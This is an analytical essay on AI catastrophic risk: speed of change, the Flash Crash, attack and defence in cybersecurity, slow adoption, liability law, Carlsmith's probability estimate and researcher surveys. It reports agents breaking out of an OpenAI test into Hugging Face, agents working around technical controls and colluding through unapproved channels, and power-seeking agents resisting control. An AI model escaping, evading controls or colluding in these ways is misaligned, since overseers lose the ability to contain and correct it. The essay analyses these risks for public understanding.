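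Leike adds that current methods depend on people being able to understand what a model does. Once developers can't follow how their models act, improving them would be like raising a score on a test that nobody can inspect or fully trust. He proposes building an AI that is only about as good as human researchers at alignment, checking its work while people still can, and having it help with stronger systems. One reader objected that copies of the same model might miss each other's mistakes.

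The available evidence therefore doesn't establish step 4 as written. It gives no reason to think intelligence itself makes AI hostile, and Anthropic's results show that developers can improve a model's behaviour considerably. But much more capable systems could still be unsafe, because their good behaviour would depend on training methods that nobody has tested on them.

Step 4 does not require misbehaviour to become more common, either. Suppose one model does something harmful in one of every 10,000 tasks, and its successor in one of every 100,000. If companies give the successor 100 times as many tasks, the number of harmful acts rises tenfold, and each act may do more damage because the model is more capable. According to *Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, the company called the model both its best-aligned so far and probably the one with the greatest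 alignment-related risk. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) judges that models across the field are becoming better aligned as they become more capable, but not fast enough to match the higher stakes.

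## Can fast change be dangerous even if AI has no harmful aims?

People could lose control of events even if developers solved misalignment and every AI system did exactly what its user asked. Millions of these systems, working on different people's plans, could change things faster than anyone could react. Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart set out this worry in AI Impacts' 2024 *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed*, and compare it to driving. At 30 metres a second, a driver who takes a second and a half to react travels 45 metres before braking, so even perfect brakes can't prevent a collision with an obstacle closer than that.

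The argument has four steps. Advanced AI tends to produce very rapid change. People need time to make choices that are better than random, because they have to notice a problem, understand it and respond before it grows. Events could move so fast that people have almost no influence over them. If people have no ongoing say in their future, it is likely to be bad by human standards.

The last step is the least secure. Grace, Young and Hart list the objection that a civilisation's survival may not depend much on deliberate steering. Nobody plans most of what keeps a country fed, for instance. But steering has sometimes mattered a lot. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that chemicals in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer, and governments agreed in 1987 to limit them. The response took 13 years, and it worked because the damage built up slowly.

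AI Impacts also records the objection that the argument would justify worry about a wide range of technologies, including many that turned out fine. Anyone who makes the argument therefore has to explain how AI is different, and the explanation depends on which kind of speed they mean.

### Four kinds of speed

AI may act faster than the people it replaces. A program can place thousands of orders or send thousands of messages before its owner reads the first one.

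AI systems may also improve faster than earlier technologies did. GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023, but no later model had led for much more than three months as of the July 8 issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). If an official spends six months studying the best model, others will probably have overtaken it by the time the findings are published. Joe Carlsmith, quoted by AI Impacts, worries about the time after a "warning shot", an early incident that shows people what could go wrong. If highly capable agents follow soon after, researchers and governments will have little time to act on what they learned.

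A third possibility is that AI speeds up other technologies, including weapons. Slow institutions can then do harm either by delaying benefits or by letting risks through. A drug company can't sell a new drug until the regulator approves it, which typically takes seven or eight years. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei is more worried that drug regulators will hold up good treatments than that they will miss dangerous ones. But American AI companies can mostly release a model unless somebody stops them, so a slow AI regulator lets the risks through.

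Finally, society may change faster. A worker who needs two years to retrain can cope with one upheaval in a career much more easily than with one every three years. This can do damage even if nothing malfunctions, and no safety test on a model would detect it.

### Growth during the response

A simple formula connects the speed of a change to the speed of the response. If a quantity doubles every D days, and people need L days to respond to it, then by the time their response takes effect it has grown by a factor of

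2^(L/D)

METR's time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, or every 196 days measured from 2019. If a response took 18 months, the time horizon would grow about 18-fold in that time at the first rate and 7-fold at the second.

An agent that can complete tasks 18 times as long is not 18 times as dangerous, because task length doesn't measure harm. Over the same 18 months, the Epoch Capabilities Index would rise by 21 points at its recent pace, and nobody knows how to convert those points into harm either. The danger might barely change for years and then jump when AI first gains a particular ability, such as breaking into well-defended networks. It might also fall if developers get better at training AI.

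The formula is more useful for working out how much warning people need. Suppose a problem does double every D days, and people first notice it when it is a tenth of the size they can't tolerate. They then have D × log₂(10) days, or about 3.3 doublings, to respond. If D is 131 days, they have 14 months, so a response that takes 18 months comes too late. The same response is in time if D is 196 days, which gives them 21 months.

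This partly answers the objection that the argument applies to every technology. The danger depends on the ratio of the response time to the time the problem takes to double, and for most technologies people have had many years to respond. Halving the response time therefore helps as much as making the problem take twice as long to double.

People can respond even faster by preparing before the problem appears, but they may prepare for the wrong one. Amodei cites the Collingridge dilemma, the observation that people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Anthropic concluded in 2023 and 2024 that detailed AI laws would probably impose pointless requirements and miss the worst risks, so it supported transparency laws instead. Amodei now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules. This was a reasonable response to the dilemma, but AI grew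 more capable in the meantime.

### The Flash Crash

A failure at machine speed has already happened in the stock market. On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, American share prices fell sharply and largely recovered within about half an hour. At its lowest, the Dow Jones Industrial Average was down almost 1,000 points on the day, or about 9%.

US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published a joint account that September. A large investor had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, when investors were already nervous. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and then rapidly traded them back and forth among themselves.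 This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period, these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

As far as the regulators could tell, none of these programs malfunctioned. Each followed its owner's instructions, and their combined actions caused the crash. US prosecutors later charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing fake orders that contributed to it. But his orders could move the market so far only because other people's programs reacted automatically.

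Futures prices stopped falling after an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading for five seconds. Many individual shares kept falling for a few more minutes, and some sold for a cent. The exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

After the crash, the SEC took five weeks to approve a trial of automatic five-minute pauses for large companies' shares that moved 10% within five minutes. A more refined system, which stops trades outside a moving band of prices, began operating in April 2013, almost three years after the crash. People took weeks or years to introduce these rules, but the rules now act within seconds. The rules also have faults. On August 24, 2015, they triggered nearly 1,300 pauses, and traders could not work out the value of funds whose shares had stopped trading.

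The Flash Crash is good evidence that fast machines can cause serious trouble without any hostile aim. It is much weaker evidence for an existential risk, because the market recovered the same afternoon. The remedy, a pause in trading, also depended on conditions that are unusual outside finance. An exchange can see every price immediately, stop all trading in a product, and cancel trades afterwards. Nobody can undo the release of a dangerous virus. A similar pause for AI would require a reliable measurement to trigger it and someone with the authority to impose it.

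### Do protections speed up too?

AI could speed up the response to a problem as well as the problem itself. If it made everything ten times as fast, people might be no worse off. But Ord thinks AI that does AI research would probably speed up capabilities more than it speeds up safety research, deliberation inside the company, or society's ability to understand and respond.

Suppose a dangerous capability is five years away and the protection against it is four years away. If AI speeds up research on both tenfold, the capability arrives in six months and the protection arrives about five weeks earlier. If AI speeds up the protective research only fivefold, the protection arrives almost four months late. If both speed up tenfold but the protection also needs six months of public consultation, which AI doesn't shorten, it arrives almost five months late. Protections often include steps like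 this because somebody has to agree to them.

Another reason to expect Ord to be right is that AI agents do best at research when a computer can score the result, and capability is usually easier to score than whether a model would behave well in a situation nobody has tried. But some protective work is easy to score too. For example, a computer can check whether a program still crashes after a repair.

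Ord cites the researchers Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt on this point, but they also make one of the best cases for the reply. In Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), they argue that people can choose which uses of AI come first. For example, a funder could speed up AI for safety research by paying for training data, designing better tests, or persuading companies to give it more computing power. Other candidates include AI that monitors for new diseases, checks compliance with treaties, or helps rivals negotiate. When progress is rapid, developing a protection a few months sooner could put it in place before the risk it is meant to counter. Someone can often speed up a protection alone, while delaying a dangerous capability may need everyone's consent.

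Forethought does not claim this will happen without effort. Markets will fund only some of the tools, and a few of the tools are themselves risky. For example, better coordination tools could help a small group seize power.

Both effects are easiest to see in software security. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview could find vulnerabilities, flaws that let an attacker into a system, without human help. Partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing were using the model to find and repair flaws before its public release. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos.

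Defenders can reasonably count this as a success, since the flaws existed whether or not anyone found them. But a repair protects a hospital only once the hospital has installed it, and attackers can read the disclosures too. Suppose the people who install repairs could only just keep up with the old record, at most about 430 a month for these organisations. At June's rate, their backlog would grow by more than 1,000 a month. The count also doesn't measure how many break-ins the repairs prevented.

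Project Glasswing gave defenders a head start, which is the kind of ordering Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt recommend. But the head start lasts only until somebody else has a comparable model, which may take only months if leads in security are about as short as leads on Epoch's index.

The evidence about attackers comes mainly from the agents that broke out of a test at OpenAI in July and got into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries that within six to 12 months a more capable group of agents, similarly misaligned, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and he thinks the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. He hasn't measured this risk, and defenders will also have better AI by then, but a network owner who takes a year to replace old equipment won't benefit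 from it in the meantime.

AI has clearly helped both attackers and defenders find flaws faster. It has not been shown to speed up installing fixes nearly as much, and the balance between attack and defence may depend on that slower step.

### Slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor think the speed of AI development matters much less than this discussion implies. In "AI as Normal Technology," they argue that benefits and risks arrive when people deploy AI rather than when a company develops it, and that people can intervene at each of the many steps in between.

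They divide the chain into four stages, each with its own speed limits. Researchers develop a capability, companies turn it into products, individuals learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt. The last stage can take decades. American air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not modernising it.

The newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* also warns against counting access to AI as use. OpenAI's reasoning models had been available for almost a year before GPT-5, but fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. Narayanan's slides of the same name report that about 40% of American adults used generative AI in 2024, but that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

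Use has grown since then but is still uneven. In Gallup's survey for the third quarter of 2026, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16% used it every day. Census Bureau figures from December show that a quarter of US businesses use AI, including more than 60% of computing and publishing firms. This is slow adoption for a technology that has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and it supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that most of the economy will take years to reorganise around AI.

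Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weaker when the harm doesn't depend on average use. One criminal with a capable model can attack a company that has never adopted AI. They accept that slow adoption is not a defence against misuse, and in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they explain that their claim about speed limits concerns the labour market. Against misuse they recommend resilience, which means spreading defences across society instead of relying on one barrier. They warn that policymakers who don't invest heavily in resilience may later need more drastic and less effective measures. Resilience takes time to build, so the response lag also applies to their remedy.

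Their use of the word "deployed" also creates a difficulty. They write that risks arrive with deployment, but also that companies now deploy new capabilities instantly to hundreds of millions of people. Diffusion, by which they mean people changing how they work, is still slow. Risks that come with diffusion will therefore build up gradually, but risks that need only access can appear on the day of release.

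### When the developer is the first user

An AI company's engineers can start using a new model before anyone outside has seen it, and they are unusually willing to change how they work. The company therefore faces almost none of the delays that slow AI adoption in a hospital or a ministry.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern" and said that serious safety questions remained unresolved, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Using AI for research had already sped up progress at Anthropic, so the part of the economy that adopts AI fastest also determines how fast AI improves.

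Harm can also start before a company releases a model. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in OpenAI's own evaluation, so outsiders had no chance to intervene during the usual stages of product design and sale. The agents needed only access to the internet. A rule that takes effect when a company releases a model would have applied too late.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge part of this problem in a footnote, where they write that their whole thesis might be wrong and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. They still don't expect self-improvement to produce superintelligence, because the limits outside the system would remain. Those limits are a good reason to doubt that a laboratory breakthrough would transform the world within weeks. But they offer less protection against an accident at the laboratory, or against a model that reaches the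 public after much faster internal progress than regulators had expected.

### Deadlines for companies and governments

Governments set several AI deadlines in the autumn of 2026. On September 29, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general.) The companies agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety team by December 31, and to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

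The table applies the response-lag formula to these dates. The figures show how far AI would progress by each deadline if recent trends continued, and they don't measure risk.

| Deadline | Days allowed | Time horizon, doubling every 131 days | Time horizon, doubling every 196 days | Rise in the ECI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accord: auditor and safety team | 93 | 1.6 times | 1.4 times | 3.6 points |
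| Accord: minimum standards | 124 | 1.9 times | 1.6 times | 4.8 points |
| UN: framework for AI risks | 365 | 6.9 times | 3.6 times | 14 points |

The accord's deadlines are quick by government standards, allowing less than one doubling at either rate. Even so, Anthropic and OpenAI both released new leading models before the first deadline. The accord was quick partly because it requires so little. It is one page long and voluntary, and Trump described the approach as "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not establish a common auditor or a single testing method. A company could therefore meet every deadline with a weak auditor and low standards.

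The UN framework could cover many more countries, but the one-year timeline is only for writing it. Governments would then have to adopt it and find a way to enforce it. Guterres leaves office at the end of December. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* quotes him as saying that governments too often "are playing catch-up", and describes the summit's appeal more modestly, as a call to begin discussions.

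Governments can move much faster when they already have the legal power to act. Fortune (2026) reports that earlier in 2026, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with US export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found similar capabilities in it. The government didn't need to pass a new law. Similarly, the five-second pause in the Flash Crash worked because the exchange had already written the rule.

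This suggests writing rules in advance that take effect when a model reaches a stated level of capability. Ord mentions enforced pauses at various levels and limits on how much capability may rise in a month. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

Measurement is a serious obstacle because AI has no equivalent of a share price, which an exchange can track at every moment. The best ECI score jumps when companies release models, so a regulator who used it to enforce a monthly limit would mostly be reacting to the timing of releases. METR's time horizon is too noisy for this purpose.

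Slowing AI down would help in the same way as responding faster. Limiting growth to one doubling during an 18-month response would require the doubling time to rise from 131 days to about 550. Amodei proposes a less drastic slowdown, in which companies take enough time to make each model safe and outside evaluators confirm that they have. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. He also says a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers.

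Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI said within hours that they agreed with Anthropic's CEO, according to NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO* (2026). Even the sponsors of three state AI laws doubt that legislation will be enough. In a September letter from the New York State Assembly (2026), they wrote that coordinated efforts to pace development were "likely the only mechanisms" capable of preventing a catastrophe.

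The main objection to slowing down is competition. According to Axios, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." If one country slows down alone, the most capable systems may soon come from a country that didn't, and the first country will have given up its lead without gaining much time. But the objection is weaker against preparing to slow down together. The open letter from AI company employees asked only for the tools to do that, as thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Those tools would take time to build, so governments that wait for an agreement with China before starting would respond that much later.

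## Is the danger inherent, or does it depend on design and use?

People who want to slow AI down usually assume that developers could use the extra time to make it safe. If AI were inherently dangerous, more time would only postpone the harm. Whether AI is inherently dangerous depends on what the phrase means, and it has at least three meanings.

The strongest claim is that AI is dangerous under every possible design, just as radium gives off radiation whatever anyone makes out of it. A weaker claim is that AI is dangerous by default, meaning it does harm unless people take special care and that care works. Airliners are dangerous by default because they crash unless designers, mechanics and pilots get many things right, but those people nearly always do, so flying is very safe. The weakest claim is that AI, like a kitchen knife, is dangerous only with certain aims, access or uses.

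The chess engine Stockfish plays far better than any person and threatens nobody, so capable AI is not always dangerous. Someone could still claim that superintelligence is inherently dangerous, but they would have to show that no design could be safe, which even the best-known pessimists don't claim.

### What the main writers claim

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that a superintelligence would kill everyone if it were built "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with anything like today's understanding of AI. This condition makes their claim narrower than the title. They argue that developers train models rather than write them line by line, and so can't choose what goals a model ends up with. They see disaster as the default outcome of current methods, and they are nearly certain that no amount of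 care would prevent it at present.

Bostrom also thinks superintelligence is dangerous by default, but he is less certain of the result. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage from his book *Superintelligence* about a machine that needs resources. He reasoned that people are made of useful atoms and depend on many other resources, so "the outcome could easily be one in which humanity quickly becomes extinct". Much of the book is about how to avoid that outcome by limiting what the machine can do or choosing its aims well.

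Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out that the comparison between people and apes is weak because chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, while people control many aspects of how they build AI. He adds that nobody knows whether this control will be good enough.

Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists alive, thinks the danger comes mainly from agency. In 2025 he and his colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a non-agentic system that would explain the world without trying to change it. They described it as "trustworthy and safe by design". One part would produce theories that explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions, with a probability for each answer. Bengio is also worried about AI in general. In 2023 he saw a "twenty percent probability that it turns out catastrophic", according to *An International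 Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

Eric Drexler described another alternative in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected advanced AI to consist of many services, each doing a limited job such as translating a document or designing a circuit. One service could develop new services. AI could then improve very quickly without anyone building a single machine with long-term goals of its own.

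Narayanan and Kapoor hold the weakest of the three claims. Their 2024 essay "AI safety is not a model property" uses email fraud as an example. A model that writes a persuasive message has no information about whether the sender is a business or a scammer, because the harm comes from the link that the sender adds. They therefore think much of the protection should come from outside the model, such as from email filters.

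None of these writers thinks that intelligence makes a machine dangerous regardless of its design. They disagree about how much care is needed to make AI safe, whether people can take that care in time, and whether to apply it to the model or its surroundings. Evidence from current models suggests that design matters, since misbehaviour has risen and fallen sharply between versions as developers changed how they trained them. But nobody knows whether the same methods would work on a superintelligent agent, so superintelligence could still be dangerous by default.

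### A test from American law

American courts have long had to decide which activities are dangerous in themselves. Normally, people who cause an accident have to pay for the damage only if they were careless, a rule called negligence. Under strict liability, they have to pay no matter how careful they were.

*The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2018) sets out the usual test for strict liability, which comes from the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of the law that judges often follow. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. Blasting with dynamite is the standard example because few people do it and rocks sometimes land in the wrong place despite every precaution.

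This test fits the claim that AI is dangerous by default, because it concerns the risk that remains even when people are careful. The possibility of a perfectly safe design doesn't matter if nobody can build one yet. Meeting the test doesn't lead to a ban. For example, construction firms still use dynamite, but they pay for any damage it causes.

Several legal scholars think advanced AI qualifies as ultrahazardous. Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, argues this partly because developers admit they don't know what their technology can do. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares a frontier AI developer to someone who keeps a pet tiger. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, made the argument after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. He reasoned that models are getting better at attacking computer systems and that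 their safeguards will always be imperfect.

The Hugging Face attack is weaker evidence for this than it looks. An accident shows that a risk remains after reasonable care only if somebody took that care, and Porcaro himself writes that OpenAI tested the model with few safeguards. California sued OpenAI in November on much the same grounds. According to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the state alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. Attorney General Rob Bonta blamed the company's culture and dismissed talk of rogue AI as science fiction. If he is right, the attack shows that careless testing is dangerous but is little evidence of what risk would remain with careful testing.

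OpenAI's defence is closer to the view that the danger is inherent. A spokesperson complained that the lawsuit singles out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If every laboratory has the problem despite trying to prevent it, ordinary care may not be enough.

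Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally applied strict liability to injuries and property damage rather than stolen data. Strict liability would therefore fit an AI-assisted attack that shut down a power grid more easily than one that stole data.

Under the requirement about common use, AI could stop being "abnormally dangerous" in law by becoming more common, without becoming any safer. Driving counts as common because so many people do it. An activity can also count if it is pervasive, so a single electricity company may qualify because its wires run everywhere. Few companies can afford to train a leading AI model, which makes training look uncommon, but a developer could reply that its product is as widespread as electricity. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, writes that strict liability will become harder to justify under this test as more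 companies build models with dangerous capabilities.

Shavell thinks courts should drop the requirement. If one person's activity is dangerous enough for strict liability, he argues, it doesn't become less dangerous when many others take it up. He found no other country that limits strict liability in this way.

Another difficulty, according to Ramakrishnan, is that courts want the danger to be "inherent in the activity itself" rather than to come from improper use, so they have generally not applied strict liability to people who sell guns. Suppose a model teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to rob a digital wallet. The developer helped cause the theft, but it seems strange to call teaching programming an abnormally dangerous activity.

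A narrower rule could cover only certain capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. Even then, Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could draw clear lines. Running a whole cyberattack, finding flaws in complicated code and finding flaws in simple code differ mainly in how much harm they are likely to cause. He prefers negligence law, under which courts can weigh the benefits of releasing a model against the risks. He also wants governments to regulate frontier AI in advance, so he is not arguing that it is safe.

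The result of the legal test therefore varies between AI systems and depends largely on what people let them do. A capable hacking agent with internet access could plausibly meet the first requirement, while a chatbot that helps doctors with diagnoses probably would not.

### Would safe designs stay in use?

A safe design protects people only if they use it and don't turn it into something else. Scientist AI would be easy to turn into an agent. A user could ask it which action is most likely to achieve some goal, take that action, report what happened and ask again. A short program could automate these steps. Together, the program and Scientist AI would pursue the user's goal, even though Scientist AI would still have no goals of its own.

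Bengio and his colleagues suggest using Scientist AI to guard other agents. It would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action will cause serious harm, and software would block the action if the estimate was above a limit. The limit would have to be very low. If agents took a million actions that each carried a one-in-a-million risk, the chance of at least one disaster would be

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

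assuming the risks were independent. Ten times as many actions would require a limit about ten times as strict to keep the total risk the same. The guard would also have to estimate tiny probabilities accurately, even for kinds of disaster that have never happened.

Checks like this cost money. If the guard used as much computing power as the agent, a rival that skipped it could run twice as many agents on the same chips. Carlsmith notes that such costs put cautious developers at a disadvantage unless they can coordinate with the others.

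Grace gives two reasons to think that non-agentic tools could survive anyway. Customers can't easily verify what an agent will do, which makes it less valuable to them. And using a tool instead of an agent may add little time to a large task. If an AI system works for a week and someone then takes ten minutes to approve the result, the delay is about 0.1%. But if it takes one-second steps and each needs ten seconds of approval, the work takes 11 times as long. If the delay on large tasks is indeed small, Grace considers it possible that agents would have a substantial advantage in fast-moving situations, while tools would do most of the large one-off jobs, such as advanced science.

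So far, developers have chosen agents even for research. Agents at OpenAI already do more hours of research work than people. This shows that agents are useful, but it doesn't show how a well-funded system like Scientist AI would compare with them.

Drexler's prediction has turned out half right. As he predicted, people give most agents limited jobs, but a few general models do nearly all of those jobs, rather than many specialised ones. Giving agents limited jobs also doesn't guarantee that they stay separate. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI said that capable agents can "collaborate through unapproved channels".

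Governments could change which designs are profitable. Under strict liability, a company would save less by skipping safety checks because it would expect to pay for more accidents. Weil admits that this fails for the worst disasters, since a bankrupt company can't pay and nobody can sue over human extinction. He proposes extra damages for near misses, small accidents that could easily have been catastrophes. These would work only if near misses were common. If there were ten for each catastrophe, courts could make companies pay for harms up to ten times as large as anyone could insure, and if there were 1,000, up to 1,000 times as large.

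### Companies and electricity

Grace tests the case for AI risk by replacing "AI" with "corporations" throughout, to see whether the same reasoning would also establish something false. Nobody knows how to give a company exactly the right goal, and maximising revenue is not the same as doing what is good for humanity. Companies also outperform individuals and can accumulate money and influence for decades. By this reasoning, corporations should take control of the future and ruin it, but few people expect that.

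Defenders of the AI argument can answer that corporations are made of people, or that corporations are not clever or consistent enough to take over. Grace replies that the argument must then explain why AI systems would lack the features that limit corporations, and offer evidence that they would lack them.

Carlsmith gives part of the explanation. Human organisations can't go far beyond human abilities, and human values guide them in ways that would not apply to a fully non-human organisation. This is a good answer, but it makes the danger depend on systems operating without people as well as outperforming them.

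A technology can have vast effects without threatening human control. Electricity transformed nearly every industry and can kill people, but nobody fears that it will take over. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly call AI "normal", a word they also apply to electricity and the internet.

Carlsmith replies that ordinary hazards are passive. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread, whereas an agent that sought power would actively resist the people trying to stop it. OpenAI has compared AI safeguards to seat belts, traffic laws and better roads. The comparison works for accidents and some misuse, but not for agents that look for ways around their safeguards. OpenAI itself said after the Hugging Face attack that capable agents can now "work around technical controls".

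The objection succeeds against arguments based only on AI's capability or large effects. To answer it, those who argue that the danger comes from agents with harmful aims must show that people are likely to build such agents and fail to control them.

### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith considered an argument of that kind about AI systems that make plans, understand how power works, and outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy and persuasion. He estimated the probability of each of its six premises, assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied these estimates to get the probability that all six are true.

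| Premise | Probability | Running product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of them seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
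| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is a risk of about 5% by 2070. In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%.

His figures reflect uncertainty about how AI will be designed and how people will respond to it, as well as about its capability. He gave the third premise a 40% probability partly because he expected ordinary tests to expose many unsafe systems. He allowed a 20% chance that people would not have strong incentives to build such agents, for instance because collections of specialised systems could do the work. If competition from non-agentic designs cut the probability of strong incentives from 80% to 40%, the total risk would halve. He also expected warning shots before any disaster that caused a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the damage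 from Hurricane Katrina.

In this calculation, fast growth alone can at most roughly double the risk. If someone treats the first two premises as certain, because AI is improving quickly and companies already build agents, and keeps Carlsmith's other numbers, the risk rises from 5.1% to 9.9%. A much higher estimate also requires believing that safe systems are harder to build than he thought, or that people will respond worse to unsafe ones. Fast growth could be a reason to believe both, since it leaves less time for research and for learning from accidents, but that is a separate argument that the growth figures don't establish.

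### Does multiplying make the answer too low?

One criticism of such calculations is that they can commit what Yudkowsky calls the "multiple stage fallacy". A writer can make almost any conclusion look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps, because people hesitate to give any step a very high probability. Ten steps at 90% each give a combined probability of 35%, and twenty give 12%.

People may also forget to take the earlier steps into account. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI is hard to control, and that two premises are both true if it is and both false if it isn't. The chance that both are true is then 50%, but someone who treated them as independent would get 25%. The same mistake could affect Carlsmith's numbers, because people who have failed to build safe systems are probably also bad at correcting unsafe ones.

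A conclusion can also be true when some of its premises are false. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without a strong commercial incentive. Carlsmith accepts this and says he would add perhaps one or two percentage points for such cases.

His main reply is that some events do require many conditions, and using fewer steps can hide how many things have to go wrong. As a check, he restated the argument with three premises and gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. He also restated both versions in terms of the probability that things go well. But he already knew the first answer and tried to keep his numbers consistent, so he admits that this does little to remove the bias.

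Other biases could push the estimate up. Carlsmith notes that he discusses AI mostly with people who worry about it, and that detailed stories about the future usually turn out wrong. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%. Giving each of six premises a probability of 46% would produce the low figure, and 86% would produce the high one. Two reasonable people could easily disagree that much about a single premise, and the differences compound when the probabilities are multiplied.

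Narayanan and Kapoor argue that probabilities of this kind are too unreliable to guide policy, partly because there are no past AI catastrophes to check them against. That is a good reason not to treat Carlsmith's 5% as a measurement. His calculation is more useful for identifying which premise two people disagree about.

### What AI researchers expect

Surveys collect many people's judgements, but the answers depend heavily on the question. AI Impacts ran the best-known survey in 2023. In one question, it asked researchers for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among 1,321 researchers. The mean was much higher because a minority gave very large numbers.

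The survey had 2,778 respondents, a response rate of 15% according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions were written from the perspective of people who fear an AI apocalypse. If others refused for the same reason, the results would exaggerate researchers' concern. At the extreme, if everyone who didn't respond would have put the risk below 5%, only about 7% of the researchers invited would put it at 5% or more. AI Impacts says it worked hard to reduce this kind of bias.

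In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked a larger group of researchers a very different question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The researchers answered in their own words. Only 3% named existential risk, and 4% named alignment and control. The most common worries were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) and misinformation (9%). Asked separately, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

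O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 authors of AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses, about 4% of the number invited. AI Impacts uses the 4% figure when it criticises their method. The 7.6% response rate that O'Donovan and colleagues report counts everyone who started the survey.

The two surveys are compatible. A researcher can think there is a 5% chance of catastrophe and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for probabilities hides how varied and uncertain researchers' views are. But their own question asks for one worry, so it doesn't show how likely researchers think the others are. Both surveys are old by AI standards. O'Donovan and colleagues published their results in March 2026 but collected the answers in June and July 2024, long before agents could do most of what they do now.

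Survey results can depend even more on who answers than on how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports the answers that the audience at a Harvard event on the subject gave to a version of the AI Impacts question. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5%, about three times the mean among the researchers AI Impacts surveyed. People who attend an event on existential risk are more likely to be worried about it.

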